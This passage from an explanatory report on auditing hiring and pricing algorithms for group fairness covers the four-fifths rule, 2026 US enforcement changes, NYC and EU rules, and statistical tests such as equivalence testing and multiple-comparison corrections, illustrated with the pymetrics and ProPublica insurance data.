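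false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

The formula follows from counting people. Of N applicants, pN are qualified, and the tool advances pN × (1 − false negative rate) of them. For each qualified person who advances, (1 − precision)/precision unqualified people advance. Dividing the number of unqualified people who advance by the total number of unqualified people, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate. For Group A, the result is 0.4/0.6 × 0.32/0.68 × 0.85 = 0.267, which matches the table.

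If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, the right-hand side differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ too. The exceptions are extreme cases, such as a tool that never advances an unqualified person. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in 2016 for systems that output a probability. Unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, no such system can meet three conditions at once: a given score means the same chance of being qualified in both groups, the average score among qualified people is the same in both groups, and so is the average score among unqualified people.

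Suppose that for another post, 400 of 1,000 people in Group A and 200 of 1,000 in Group B are qualified. The employer requires a false negative rate of 20 percent for both groups, so 320 and 160 qualified people advance. The employer can then equalise one more metric by varying how many unqualified people advance from each group.

| Second metric made equal | Unqualified who advance (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | Precision (A, B) | Selection rate (A, B) |
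|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 60, 80 | 10%, 10% | 84%, 67% | 38%, 24% |
| Precision | 80, 40 | 13%, 5% | 80%, 80% | 40%, 20% |
| Selection rate | 80, 240 | 13%, 30% | 80%, 40% | 40%, 40% |

A perfect tool would equalise both error rates and precision, but it would still select 40 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other.

The theorems concern exact equality, but real policies allow small differences. Suppose two groups had base rates of 40 and 35 percent, and a tool had a false negative rate of 20 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent in both. Its precision would be 84 percent in the first group and 81 percent in the second, and its selection rates would be 38 and 34.5 percent. These differences are all well under 8 points. An employer that wants to promise several metrics should therefore first measure the gap between the base rates.

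A difference in base rates may come from discrimination. In Napolitano's example, a hiring tool learns from records of past successful hires, in which a group that employers used to reject appears less often. Equalising precision against these records would perpetuate that discrimination.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical limit on a fairness metric comes from American employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school education or a pass in an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court held that Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, can forbid such requirements even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability.

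In 1978, four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted joint guidelines on how to apply it. As the Federal Register (1978) explains, a practice with an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group is illegal unless business necessity justifies it. The four-fifths rule gives the agencies a number for adverse impact. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), they generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of it. For the screening tool,

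impact ratio = selection rate of Group B / selection rate of Group A = 0.39/0.50 = 0.78

which is just below the limit of 0.8.

A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look more closely but does not prove a violation. In court, the applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would cause less disparity.

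The 0.80 limit would be a poor pass mark because the tool could reach it by advancing ten more unqualified people from Group B or by rejecting 13 more people from Group A. Neither change would help qualified applicants in Group B.

The rule is also unreliable in small samples. If 10 of 20 applicants advance from one group and 8 of 20 from the other, the ratio is exactly 0.80 and the tool passes. If one fewer applicant advances from the second group, the ratio drops to 0.70 and the tool fails. Even a tool that gave every applicant the same 50 percent chance of advancing would produce a ratio below 0.8 in about 46 percent of samples of this size.

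At high selection rates, the rule misses large differences in rejection rates. If a tool advances 99 percent of one group and 97 percent of another, the ratio is 0.98, far above the limit, although the second group is three times as likely to be rejected. At low selection rates, the rule is strict. Rates of 1 percent and 0.7 percent give a ratio of 0.70, below the limit, although the difference is 3 people in 1,000. Under the guidelines, agencies may disregard a low ratio that rests on small numbers, and they may act on a higher one if the difference is significant both statistically and in practice.

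A limit on the difference, such as the employer's 8 points, can also be too loose when error rates are low. It would accept false negative rates of 1 percent for one group and 9 percent for the other. An employer that expects low error rates should set a smaller limit on the difference or limit the ratio as well.

### American enforcement in late 2026

The EEOC once expected to apply these rules to AI, and its *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how to assess adverse impact when employers use AI tools to select people. The federal government has since turned against disparate-impact liability altogether.

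The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, makes the main legal argument. It concludes that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent. On this reading, statistics may serve as evidence of intentional discrimination, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

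The opinion also argues that fear of liability pushes employers into decisions based on race. Its example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better. In 2009, the Supreme Court ruled that discarding them was discrimination, since the department lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and treats even a neutral-looking change as discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer that adjusted its screening tool to raise a racial impact ratio from 0.78 to 0.80 would be taking a legal risk.

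The National Women's Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, defends the liability, arguing that the threat of such claims has made employers examine their selection criteria more rigorously. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on how employers respond to a low ratio. All applicants benefit if employers find and drop a requirement unrelated to the job, but the Court condemned changing individual results until the ratio is right.

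In July, the EEOC published a plan to rescind its interpretation of the guidelines. It projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, though the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) cautions that such dates are aspirational. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. On 8 December, the commission voted 2 to 1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Investigators had used those reports to decide which employers to examine. The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, has argued that they can still subpoena such data. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC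 Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

Title VII still allows disparate-impact claims, which Congress wrote into it in 1991, and the National Law Review notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still pursue them. Withdrawing the guidelines would mainly deprive employers of an officially accepted way to defend a selection procedure. An employer with a ratio of 0.78 is now less likely to face a federal investigation over it, but a rejected applicant can still sue.

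### How averages hid adverse impact at one vendor

The four-fifths rule can also give the wrong answer if testers apply it to the wrong set of decisions. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all of which went through one vendor, pymetrics, between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics gave the researchers the data but could not edit or veto their work.

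Applicants to these positions played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how random people in its database played. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as recommendations. Applicants who scored below 0.5 were unlikely to receive further attention, since a position drew 2,404 applications on average.

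Earlier research by pymetrics had pooled all the applications and found no difference that would prompt scrutiny under American rules. Bommasani and colleagues pooled the data and got the same result, then examined each position separately because adverse impact is assessed job by job under the 1978 guidelines. They included only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, and counted a position as having an adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

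| Group | Overall selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 0.5% |

The overall ratio for Black applicants was 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, well above the limit. Yet the models had an adverse impact on them in 136 of 772 positions. After the correction for false alarms that hundreds of tests will produce by chance, 82 positions remain. These positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, about a quarter of that group's total, and 30.7 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications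 would have received a recommendation. The corresponding number for Asian applicants is 29,320.

An average can hide positions with adverse impact in two ways. The simpler is dilution, since most positions showed no adverse impact and outweighed those that did. The average can also mislead when groups apply to different positions. Suppose the screening tool's provider serves two positions, and the tool selects Group B at three-quarters of Group A's rate in both.

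| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio for Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 160 of 200 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Position 2 | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 1.00 |

In the pooled figures, Group B has the highest selection rate, so its ratio is 1.00 by definition. It looks favoured only because most of its members applied for the position that was easier to get. Even moderate pooling can hide adverse impact in individual positions. When Bommasani and colleagues combined positions by type of occupation, the ratios for Black and Asian applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering. In computing and mathematics, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, although 15 of the 48 positions tested had an adverse impact before correction.

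An employer should therefore apply its criterion to each position separately, but this leaves fewer applicants in each test and brings back the problem of small samples. For positions with few applicants, the correct verdict will often be "insufficient information".

The data on race have serious gaps. Only about 40 percent of applicants reported their race, and the researchers did not try to infer it for the rest. They expect their figures to be too low as a result, because they counted fewer people from the affected groups and had to leave out positions with too few reports. But applicants who reported their race may also differ from those who did not, which could shift the measured rates in either direction. Employers decided whether pymetrics could collect the data, so the positions in the test are not a random selection. The race categories were American, but many applicants lived elsewhere,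 and London was the most common city in the data.

The study also has no independent measure of who was qualified, so it can report selection rates but not false negative rates or precision. Nor can it show whether an equally good model with less adverse impact was available. Resume screening may behave differently from games. The result is strong evidence that pooled ratios can hide adverse impact in deployed tools, but it does not show that these employers broke the law.

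Bommasani and colleagues found another harm that no comparison between groups would reveal. Each employer could meet its own fairness criterion while all of them rejected the same people. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent received no recommendation, more than one would expect if the models' decisions had been independent. The applicants' game results stayed on file for 330 days, so similar models kept scoring the same data. In a simulation where a sample of applicants applied more widely, an applicant needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of rejection everywhere to below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

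### New York City's published ratios

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 to regulate automated hiring tools directly. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and must publish a summary. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.78, or 0.40, and keep using the tool, although the figure could help an applicant who sues under another law.

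Publishing the figures can work without a limit if applicants, journalists and competitors read them, but few employers have published any. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. These counts do not give the rate of violations, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer without a report may have no covered tool, may have interpreted the law narrowly, or may be breaking it, and an outsider cannot tell which. An employer that expects a poor ratio has a reason to interpret the law narrowly.

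The ratios that do appear may also be averages like those that misled observers of pymetrics. The city's rules let a vendor give an auditor historical data from several employers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the official example appears to merge all the data before calculating the ratios. Under that method, pymetrics could have published a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants. The researchers recommend that auditors measure each position separately.

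### A European draft that leaves the choice to providers

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but leaves the technical detail to European standards bodies. Their draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. DIN, the German standards institute, lists it as a draft dated November 2026 on its project page, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

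The text can still change. Even after adoption, it will have full legal effect only once the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission did this in October for the first standard under the Act, which covers quality management. Providers that follow a cited standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The standards bodies have about a year to finish, since the EU has postponed the duties for hiring tools from August 2026 to December 2027.

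According to Napolitano, the draft would require a provider to identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. For each risk, the provider chooses a metric and justifies the choice. It also sets its tolerances before testing, so that it cannot fit them to the results. It records all of this in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. The draft acknowledges that a system cannot optimise all the metrics at once, and it places the burden of proving that the system is acceptable on the provider. Providers must test the data and the system's output, but the draft only recommends testing real-world outcomes.

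For the screening tool, the profile might list the risk that qualified people in Group B lose a fair chance at a job. It would set a tolerance of 8 points for the difference in false negative rates, a metric chosen because selection rates ignore qualifications. If the tool normally rejects 15 percent of qualified people in Group A, it could reject 23 percent of those in Group B, a rate about one and a half times as high, and still be within the tolerance. The hard part for the employer would be explaining why that gap is acceptable and why a tolerance of 4 points would not be feasible.

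Napolitano objects that only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. Applicants have no right to know in advance which metric a provider has chosen or how large a difference it accepts. Most providers of high-risk systems also assess their own compliance, without an external audit before deployment. According to DIN, the standard includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", which gives companies considerable influence over what counts as bias.

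### One limit for all or a justified limit for each system

The regimes differ in who chooses the metric and the limit.

| Regime | Metric | Limit | If the system misses the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| American guidelines of 1978 | Impact ratio | 0.8, set by federal agencies | Agencies treat it as evidence of adverse impact |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Impact ratio | None | Not applicable; the employer publishes the ratio |
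| Draft prEN 18283 | Chosen and justified by the provider | Set by the provider before testing | The provider has not shown the system to be acceptable |

The best argument for a uniform limit is that outsiders can apply it without the company's help in choosing the test. Bommasani and colleagues could check hundreds of positions against 0.8 because the limit was public and the same for every employer. If each of the 156 employers had chosen its own metric and tolerance, the researchers would first have had to obtain and evaluate 156 justifications. A uniform limit also prevents a provider from choosing the metric on which its tool does well. The screening tool is within 8 points on only one of its four metrics, the false negative rate, and a provider that knew this from earlier trials could easily write a respectable justification for choosing that metric.

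The argument for local limits is that systems differ. A ratio of 0.8 is far too lenient for a tool that advances 97 to 99 percent of applicants, and it is almost meaningless for 20 people. It also doesn't account for qualifications, which matter far more for some jobs than for others. *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) describes the same difficulty as a dilemma for the European standards bodies, whose guidance may be too vague to help anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems and social values. The paper also reports doubts about whether technical committees have the legitimacy to settle such questions. A uniform number would require someone to settle them for every system.

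The two approaches can be combined by using the uniform metric to decide when a provider must explain its results and the local one to decide whether the system passes. Public authorities would choose a simple uniform metric that anyone can compute, and a provider whose system misses the limit would have to publish its reasons. The provider would still choose the metric and tolerance for its own criterion, but would have to publish those too. This would make it harder for providers to conceal unfairness by choosing a favourable metric, but small samples would produce some false alarms.

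With a ratio of 0.78, the employer would have to explain the screening tool's leniency towards unqualified applicants in Group A, which clause (a) does not cover. If the tool rejected unqualified applicants at the same rate in Group A as in Group B, it would advance 410 people from Group A, and the ratio would rise to 0.95. The employer could make that correction without rejecting any more qualified people, provided the tool can distinguish unqualified applicants from qualified ones as well in Group A as it does in Group B.

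## Statistical tests for differences in error rates between groups

Once an employer has chosen a metric and a tolerance, it needs a test to decide whether the system passes. For clause (a), the measured difference in false negative rates is 5 points, and the tolerance is 8. The employer could use a significance test or an equivalence test, but collecting more data can make the system more likely to fail the first and pass the second.

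### The two-proportion z-test

The z-test compares the measured difference with the differences that chance would typically produce if the true rates were equal. Under that assumption, the best estimate of the common rate comes from pooling the groups. The tool rejected 140 of 800 qualified people, or 17.5 percent. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference, is

√(0.175 × 0.825 × (1/400 + 1/400)) = 0.0269

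and the test statistic is

z = (0.20 − 0.15) / 0.0269 = 1.86

If the true error rates were equal, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 in only 5 percent of samples. By convention, a difference is statistically significant only if z is outside that range. The tool's z is 1.86, so the difference is not significant. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large by chance alone, is 0.06.

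An observed difference of 5 points in error rates fits a true difference of 10 points about as well as it fits zero, because 5 lies halfway between the two. An employer might still report this result as "no evidence of unfairness".

The z-test also relies on an approximation that is inaccurate for small groups. Suppose a tool rejects none of 10 qualified people in one group and 4 of 10 in another. The z-test gives a p-value of 0.025, which is significant at the 5 percent level. Fisher's exact test instead counts the ways 4 rejections can fall among 20 people. Of the 4,845 ways, 210 put all four rejections in the second group and 210 put them all in the first, so the p-value is 420/4,845, or 0.087, which is not significant. A common rule of thumb is to use an exact test when any expected count is below 5. Ordinary confidence intervals can also mislead in small groups. For a group with no rejections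 among 10 people, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies no uncertainty about the group's rate, but a true rate of 26 percent would still produce no rejections in about one such sample in 20.

In very small groups, no method can find a disparity. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many rejections a group needs before its rate differs significantly from everyone else's. If a system rejects half of all people, a group of 10 needs at least 9 rejections. If it rejects 90 percent, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected, for the difference to be significant. Below that size, a rule of "pass unless the difference is significant" would pass the system however it treated the group.

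### Testing against the tolerance

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least as large as the tolerance, and it gives a pass only if the data contradict this. The usual version comes from drug regulation, where a company must show that two products act alike. It consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5 percent level, because clause (a) limits the difference in both directions. The standard error no longer assumes equal rates:

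√(0.15 × 0.85/400 + 0.20 × 0.80/400) = 0.0268

The first test checks whether the data rule out a false negative rate for Group B that is 8 or more percentage points higher than Group A's, and the second checks whether they rule out one that is 8 or more points lower.

z₁ = (0.05 − 0.08) / 0.0268 = −1.12, with a p-value of 0.13

z₂ = (0.05 + 0.08) / 0.0268 = 4.85, with a p-value below 0.001

A pass requires both p-values to be below 0.05. The data easily rule out serious harm to Group A, but not to Group B.

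A 90 percent confidence interval leads to the same conclusion in one step:

0.05 ± 1.645 × 0.0268, or from 0.6 to 9.4 percentage points

The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each end corresponds to a one-sided test at 5 percent. The tool would pass if the whole interval lay between −8 and 8 percentage points and fail if it lay entirely outside that range. It does neither, so the verdict is again "insufficient information". If the tool still rejected 60 people in Group A, it would pass with 60 to 74 rejections among Group B's 400 qualified people, get "insufficient information" with 75 to 110, and fail with 111 or more.

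Now suppose the employer tests 1,600 qualified people in each group and finds the same two rates.

| Qualified people per group | z-test for any difference | 90% interval | Verdict at a tolerance of 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | z = 1.86, not significant | 0.6 to 9.4 points | Insufficient information |
| 1,600 | z = 3.72, significant | 2.8 to 7.2 points | Pass |

With the larger sample, the tool passes even though the z-test shows a significant difference in error rates between the groups. These results are consistent because the difference is smaller than the policy allows.

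### Who bears the burden of proof

In a significance test, the system is assumed to treat groups equally until the data show otherwise, so anyone who suspects a problem has to supply the evidence. In an equivalence test, uncertainty counts against the employer, who can reduce it by testing more people. Huang and Hooker argue in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) that the firm should bear the burden of proof because it controls the system.

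Under a 2023 draft Colorado rule, a life insurer's model passes unless results differ significantly between racial groups. The size of the gap matters only if the difference is significant, and the limit for approval rates is then 5 percentage points. An insurer that approved 85 of 100 applicants in one group and 75 of 100 in another would pass despite the 10-point gap, because z is only 1.77, below the 1.96 usually required for significance.

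Putting the burden of proof on the firm can also cause problems for small employers, which may never see enough qualified applicants to prove compliance. If an employer in this position treated "insufficient information" as a fail, it could never use a tool, however fair. Its policy should therefore set a separate consequence for this third verdict. For example, the employer might use the tool for a limited period while recruiters review every rejection, which would also produce the missing data.

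### How many people a pass requires

The sample size follows from the rule for passing. Let δ be the tolerance, Δ the true difference and n the number of qualified people in each group. A pass requires the measured difference plus 1.645 standard errors to be below δ. Measured differences scatter around Δ, and 80 percent of them fall below Δ plus 0.84 standard errors. The tool therefore has an 80 percent chance of passing if

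δ − Δ = (1.645 + 0.84) × √(V/n), where V = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)

and p_A and p_B are the true false negative rates. Solving for n gives

n = V × (1.645 + 0.84)² / (δ − Δ)²

If the true rates are 15 and 20 percent, V is 0.2875, and a tolerance of 8 points requires about 1,975 qualified people per group. The chance of a pass is 72 percent with 1,600 people per group and 30 percent with 400. The formula leaves out the lower limit of −8 points, which has little effect on the result when the true difference is 5 points.

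| Tolerance | Distance from the true difference of 5 points | Qualified people per group | Applicants per group, if 40% are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5 points | 710 | 1,800 |
| 8 points | 3 points | 1,975 | 4,900 |
| 7 points | 2 points | 4,450 | 11,100 |
| 6 points | 1 point | 17,800 | 44,400 |

Halving the distance between the true difference and the tolerance quadruples the required sample size. Testing a tool with an error rate of 15 percent in both groups would require only about 340 qualified people per group at a tolerance of 8 points, even after accounting for the lower limit. Reducing the gap may therefore take less work than proving that it is small enough.

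Huang and Hooker use a formula of the same form for more complicated comparisons, but estimate the variance from a pilot sample. To plan a test, an employer needs an estimate of the variance and a guess at the true difference. If the guess is too optimistic, the test will probably end in "insufficient information".

Groups are rarely the same size, and the size of the smallest one largely determines how many people a test needs. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), which describes a procedure for auditing clinical risk models, notes that when testers compare how often a model detects a disease, only the positive cases in the smaller group count as the effective sample. For the screening tool, the equivalent is the number of qualified people in the smaller group. If Group B makes up half of all applicants, the employer needs about 9,900 applicants for an 80 percent chance of a pass.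 If Group B makes up 10 percent, the employer needs about 30,000, and at 2 percent about 140,000.

More data on Group A cannot make up for too little data on Group B. Even if the employer knew Group A's rate exactly, it would need about 1,100 qualified people from Group B. Recruiters could save work by assessing everyone in Group B but only a sample of Group A, though they would still have to wait until enough members of Group B had applied.

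### Testing many groups at once

A significance test at the 5 percent level raises a false alarm in 5 percent of comparisons where no difference exists. If testers run 20 independent comparisons and there is no true difference in any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64 percent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result counts only if its p-value is 0.0025 or less, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at no more than 5 percent.

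The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of all flags, here to 5 percent. Testers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and give each a limit equal to its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.05. They then flag the largest p-value that is within its limit, along with every smaller one. If the employer uses its tool for eight positions and compares Groups A and B in each, the limits rise from 0.00625 for the smallest p-value to 0.05 for the largest.

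| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.00625 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.0125 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.01875 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.03125 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.0375 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.04375 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.05 | No | No |

The third p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure also flags the second, even though it slightly exceeds its own limit. The employer would investigate five positions without correction, three with Benjamini–Hochberg and only one with Bonferroni.

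Correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms but causes more violations to be missed. If the actual false negative rates are 15 percent in one group and 23 percent in the other, with 400 qualified people in each, the Bonferroni correction for 20 tests reduces a z-test's chance of detecting the difference from 82 to 44 percent. In the pymetrics study by Bommasani and colleagues, 54 positions with an apparent adverse impact on Black applicants were no longer flagged after correction, and nobody can tell how many of them were false alarms.

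Equivalence tests need no correction for multiple comparisons if the policy requires every group to pass. A tool with a violation in any group can pass only if that group's own test misses it, so when each test is run at the 5 percent level, the chance of a false pass for the whole tool is at most 5 percent. However, the chance that a fair tool fails increases with the number of groups.

Intersecting groups, such as women over 50 from one ethnic minority, make both problems worse because they are numerous and small. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups produce 40 combinations. If the employer's 800 qualified people were divided evenly among them, each group would have 20 people. The 90 percent interval for the difference between one of these groups and everyone else would extend about 14 points in each direction, so the group could not pass at a tolerance of 8 points even if the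 measured difference were zero.

A fixed limit that ignores uncertainty can give inconsistent results for small groups. Ferrara and colleagues tested a model for predicting reoffending on COMPAS data, a widely used set of records on American defendants, and repeated the test on 20 random splits of the data. A fixed limit of 10 points flagged one small group in about half of the splits. Their own interval-based test never found a significant violation in that group. Its results were more consistent, but with a group this small, they leave open whether there is a violation.

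*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score for each group, the "significant excess", which is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the group's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. This is useful in training, where a model might otherwise lose accuracy by correcting differences that are only noise. It would be a poor pass criterion, because a group with too few people to reveal a difference gets the same score as a group treated equally. If the scores were averaged across groups, an employer could improve its result by adding tiny groups.

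A list of significant results also partly reflects which groups have more data. Roy and colleagues compared patient groups along 15 characteristics, such as insurance and income, in 16 simulated disease tasks. The number of tasks in which a characteristic showed a significant disparity had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the disparity. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each disparity by the smallest one the test could have detected. The data were synthetic, so these figures describe the audit method and not real hospitals. An employer should publish the interval for every group it examined, including those with no significant result, so readers can distinguish small differences from small samples.

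### Certifying a violation or screening for one

An auditor trying to prove a violation needs a different test from an employer trying to prove compliance. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) starts from the assumption that the disparity is between zero and the tolerance, and certifies a violation only if a lower confidence bound exceeds the tolerance. This is the "fail" half of the three-verdict rule, and it suits an authority that intends to impose a penalty. For the screening tool, the lower bound is 0.6 points, far below the tolerance of 8, so the data from the same 800 people prove neither compliance nor a violation.

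Tang and colleagues also offer screening tests for when missing a violation is worse than raising an unnecessary alert. These tests randomly split a group's members into two halves and pair each member of one half with a member of the other. The sum of each pair provides evidence about the disparity, which counts only if the estimate is far enough above the tolerance. The difference within each pair provides a baseline. In simulations, they divided 1,000 observations among 26 groups, set a tolerance of 0.25 standard deviations and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The table compares certification with the more sensitive of the two screening tests for normally distributed data.

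| Simulated situation | Result | Certification | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disparity in any group | Audits with a false flag | 0% | 30% |
| Every group exactly at the tolerance | Audits with a false flag | 5% | 90% |
| Half the groups 0.25 above the tolerance | Violations found | 19% | 58% |
| Half the groups 0.25 above the tolerance | Average share of flags that are false | 4% | 16% |

Screening found three times as many violations, but it also raised an alarm in 30 percent of audits with no violation. Some of these false alarms come from the baseline, which carries no information about the disparity because the true average difference between random members of the same group is always zero. An employer could get a simpler early warning by raising the significance level of an ordinary one-sided test, say from 5 to 20 percent. With either method, the sensible response to an alert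 is to collect more data on that group.

The researchers also applied their tests to COMPAS's own risk scores, comparing precision, here the share of high-scoring defendants who went on to reoffend. At 90 percent confidence, this share was at least 2.5 percentage points higher among Black defendants than among white defendants. The verdict depends on the chosen tolerance. A tolerance of 1 point gives a certified violation, while a tolerance of 3 points gives neither a certificate nor an alert. The lower bound of 2.5 points is probably too high, because the method treats the white defendants' rate as practically free of sampling error even though the researchers estimated it from the same data. This makes the violation at 1 point less certain than it appears.

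### Deterministic systems and 34 insurers

Many audits use regression to compare groups after accounting for legitimate factors. An auditor of car insurance, for example, might model the premium as a function of accident risk and neighbourhood to check whether premiums are higher in minority neighbourhoods at the same level of risk. The ordinary standard error for such a comparison is calculated as if the unexplained variation were random noise with the same spread everywhere.

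Huang and Hooker point out that a pricing algorithm usually contains no such noise, because the same customer profile always gets the same quote. The unexplained part is what the auditor's simple model misses in the insurer's formula, and it may be much larger in some neighbourhoods than in others. The ordinary variance formula, σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, applies a single average σ² to every observation, with X standing for the table of factors in the audit model. The "sandwich" formula uses each observation's own unexplained part, rᵢ:

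(XᵀX)⁻¹ (Σ xᵢxᵢᵀrᵢ²) (XᵀX)⁻¹

where xᵢ contains the factors for observation i. Statisticians already used this formula for noise of uneven size. Huang and Hooker show that it is also right when there is no noise at all and the uncertainty comes only from which profiles are in the sample. They use a version that adjusts for unusual profiles.

The employer's interval for clause (a) does not need this correction, even if the screening tool is deterministic, because it already uses a separate variance for each group. The correction would matter if the employer ran a regression that also accounted for experience or education.

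To see how much the formula matters, Huang and Hooker reanalysed insurance quotes that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2017. The data cover 34 insurers and 923 Illinois postcodes, of which 104 have populations that are at least half non-white. Every quote is for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents. The corrected standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the ordinary ones. The ordinary errors were therefore too large in some cases and too small in others, so an auditor could not have corrected them by always widening the intervals.

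After accounting for accident risk and location in Chicago, premiums in minority postcodes were between $34 and $158 a year higher, depending on the insurer. The audit required the ratio of premiums to be between 0.80 and 1.25, and the gap to be at most 5 percent of the average premium, or $18.51. All 34 insurers failed, but only because of the limit on the gap. Applying the three-verdict rule to each tolerance separately, with the intervals the paper reports, gives the following counts.

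| Tolerance | Pass | Insufficient information | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| Gap of at most $18.51 | 0 | 0 | 34 |

The ratio is a version of the four-fifths rule. If it were applied to prices, an insurer could charge minority neighbourhoods up to 25% more than other neighbourhoods and still pass.

Huang and Hooker also tested for proxy discrimination, in which a permitted factor stands in for race. They fitted the regression with and without the minority variable and measured how much the coefficient for accident risk changed. A large change suggests that the coefficient had included part of the effect of race. The usual standard error for the change treats the two regressions as if they used separate data. Since both use the same quotes, most of their errors cancel, and the corrected standard error was 92 percent smaller on average. For Farmers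 Automobile, the coefficient changed by 22 percent, and the correction raised z from 1.07 to 12.59.

The change was not significant for any insurer with the usual formula, but it was significant for all 34 with the corrected one. Of these, 16 also exceeded the minimum change of 10 percent that the researchers required before flagging an insurer. They describe that minimum as their own judgement, and some insurers fell just on either side of it. Geico Indemnity was flagged at 10.2 percent, while Metropolitan Group, at 9.3 percent, was not.

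The data are too coarse to establish that any of these insurers discriminated. They compare neighbourhoods rather than people, so they cannot show whether a Black driver pays more than a white driver in the same street. The measure of accident risk is the average loss per insured vehicle in each postcode from 2012 to 2014, which pools losses across insurers and so does not reflect any single insurer's losses. The insurance industry disputed ProPublica's analysis partly for this reason. Factors the audit could not observe may explain some of the gap. The intervals may also be too narrow, because they treat postcodes as independent while insurers often set prices for larger territories. A regulator with data on individual policies could avoid most of these problems.

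### Wrong labels

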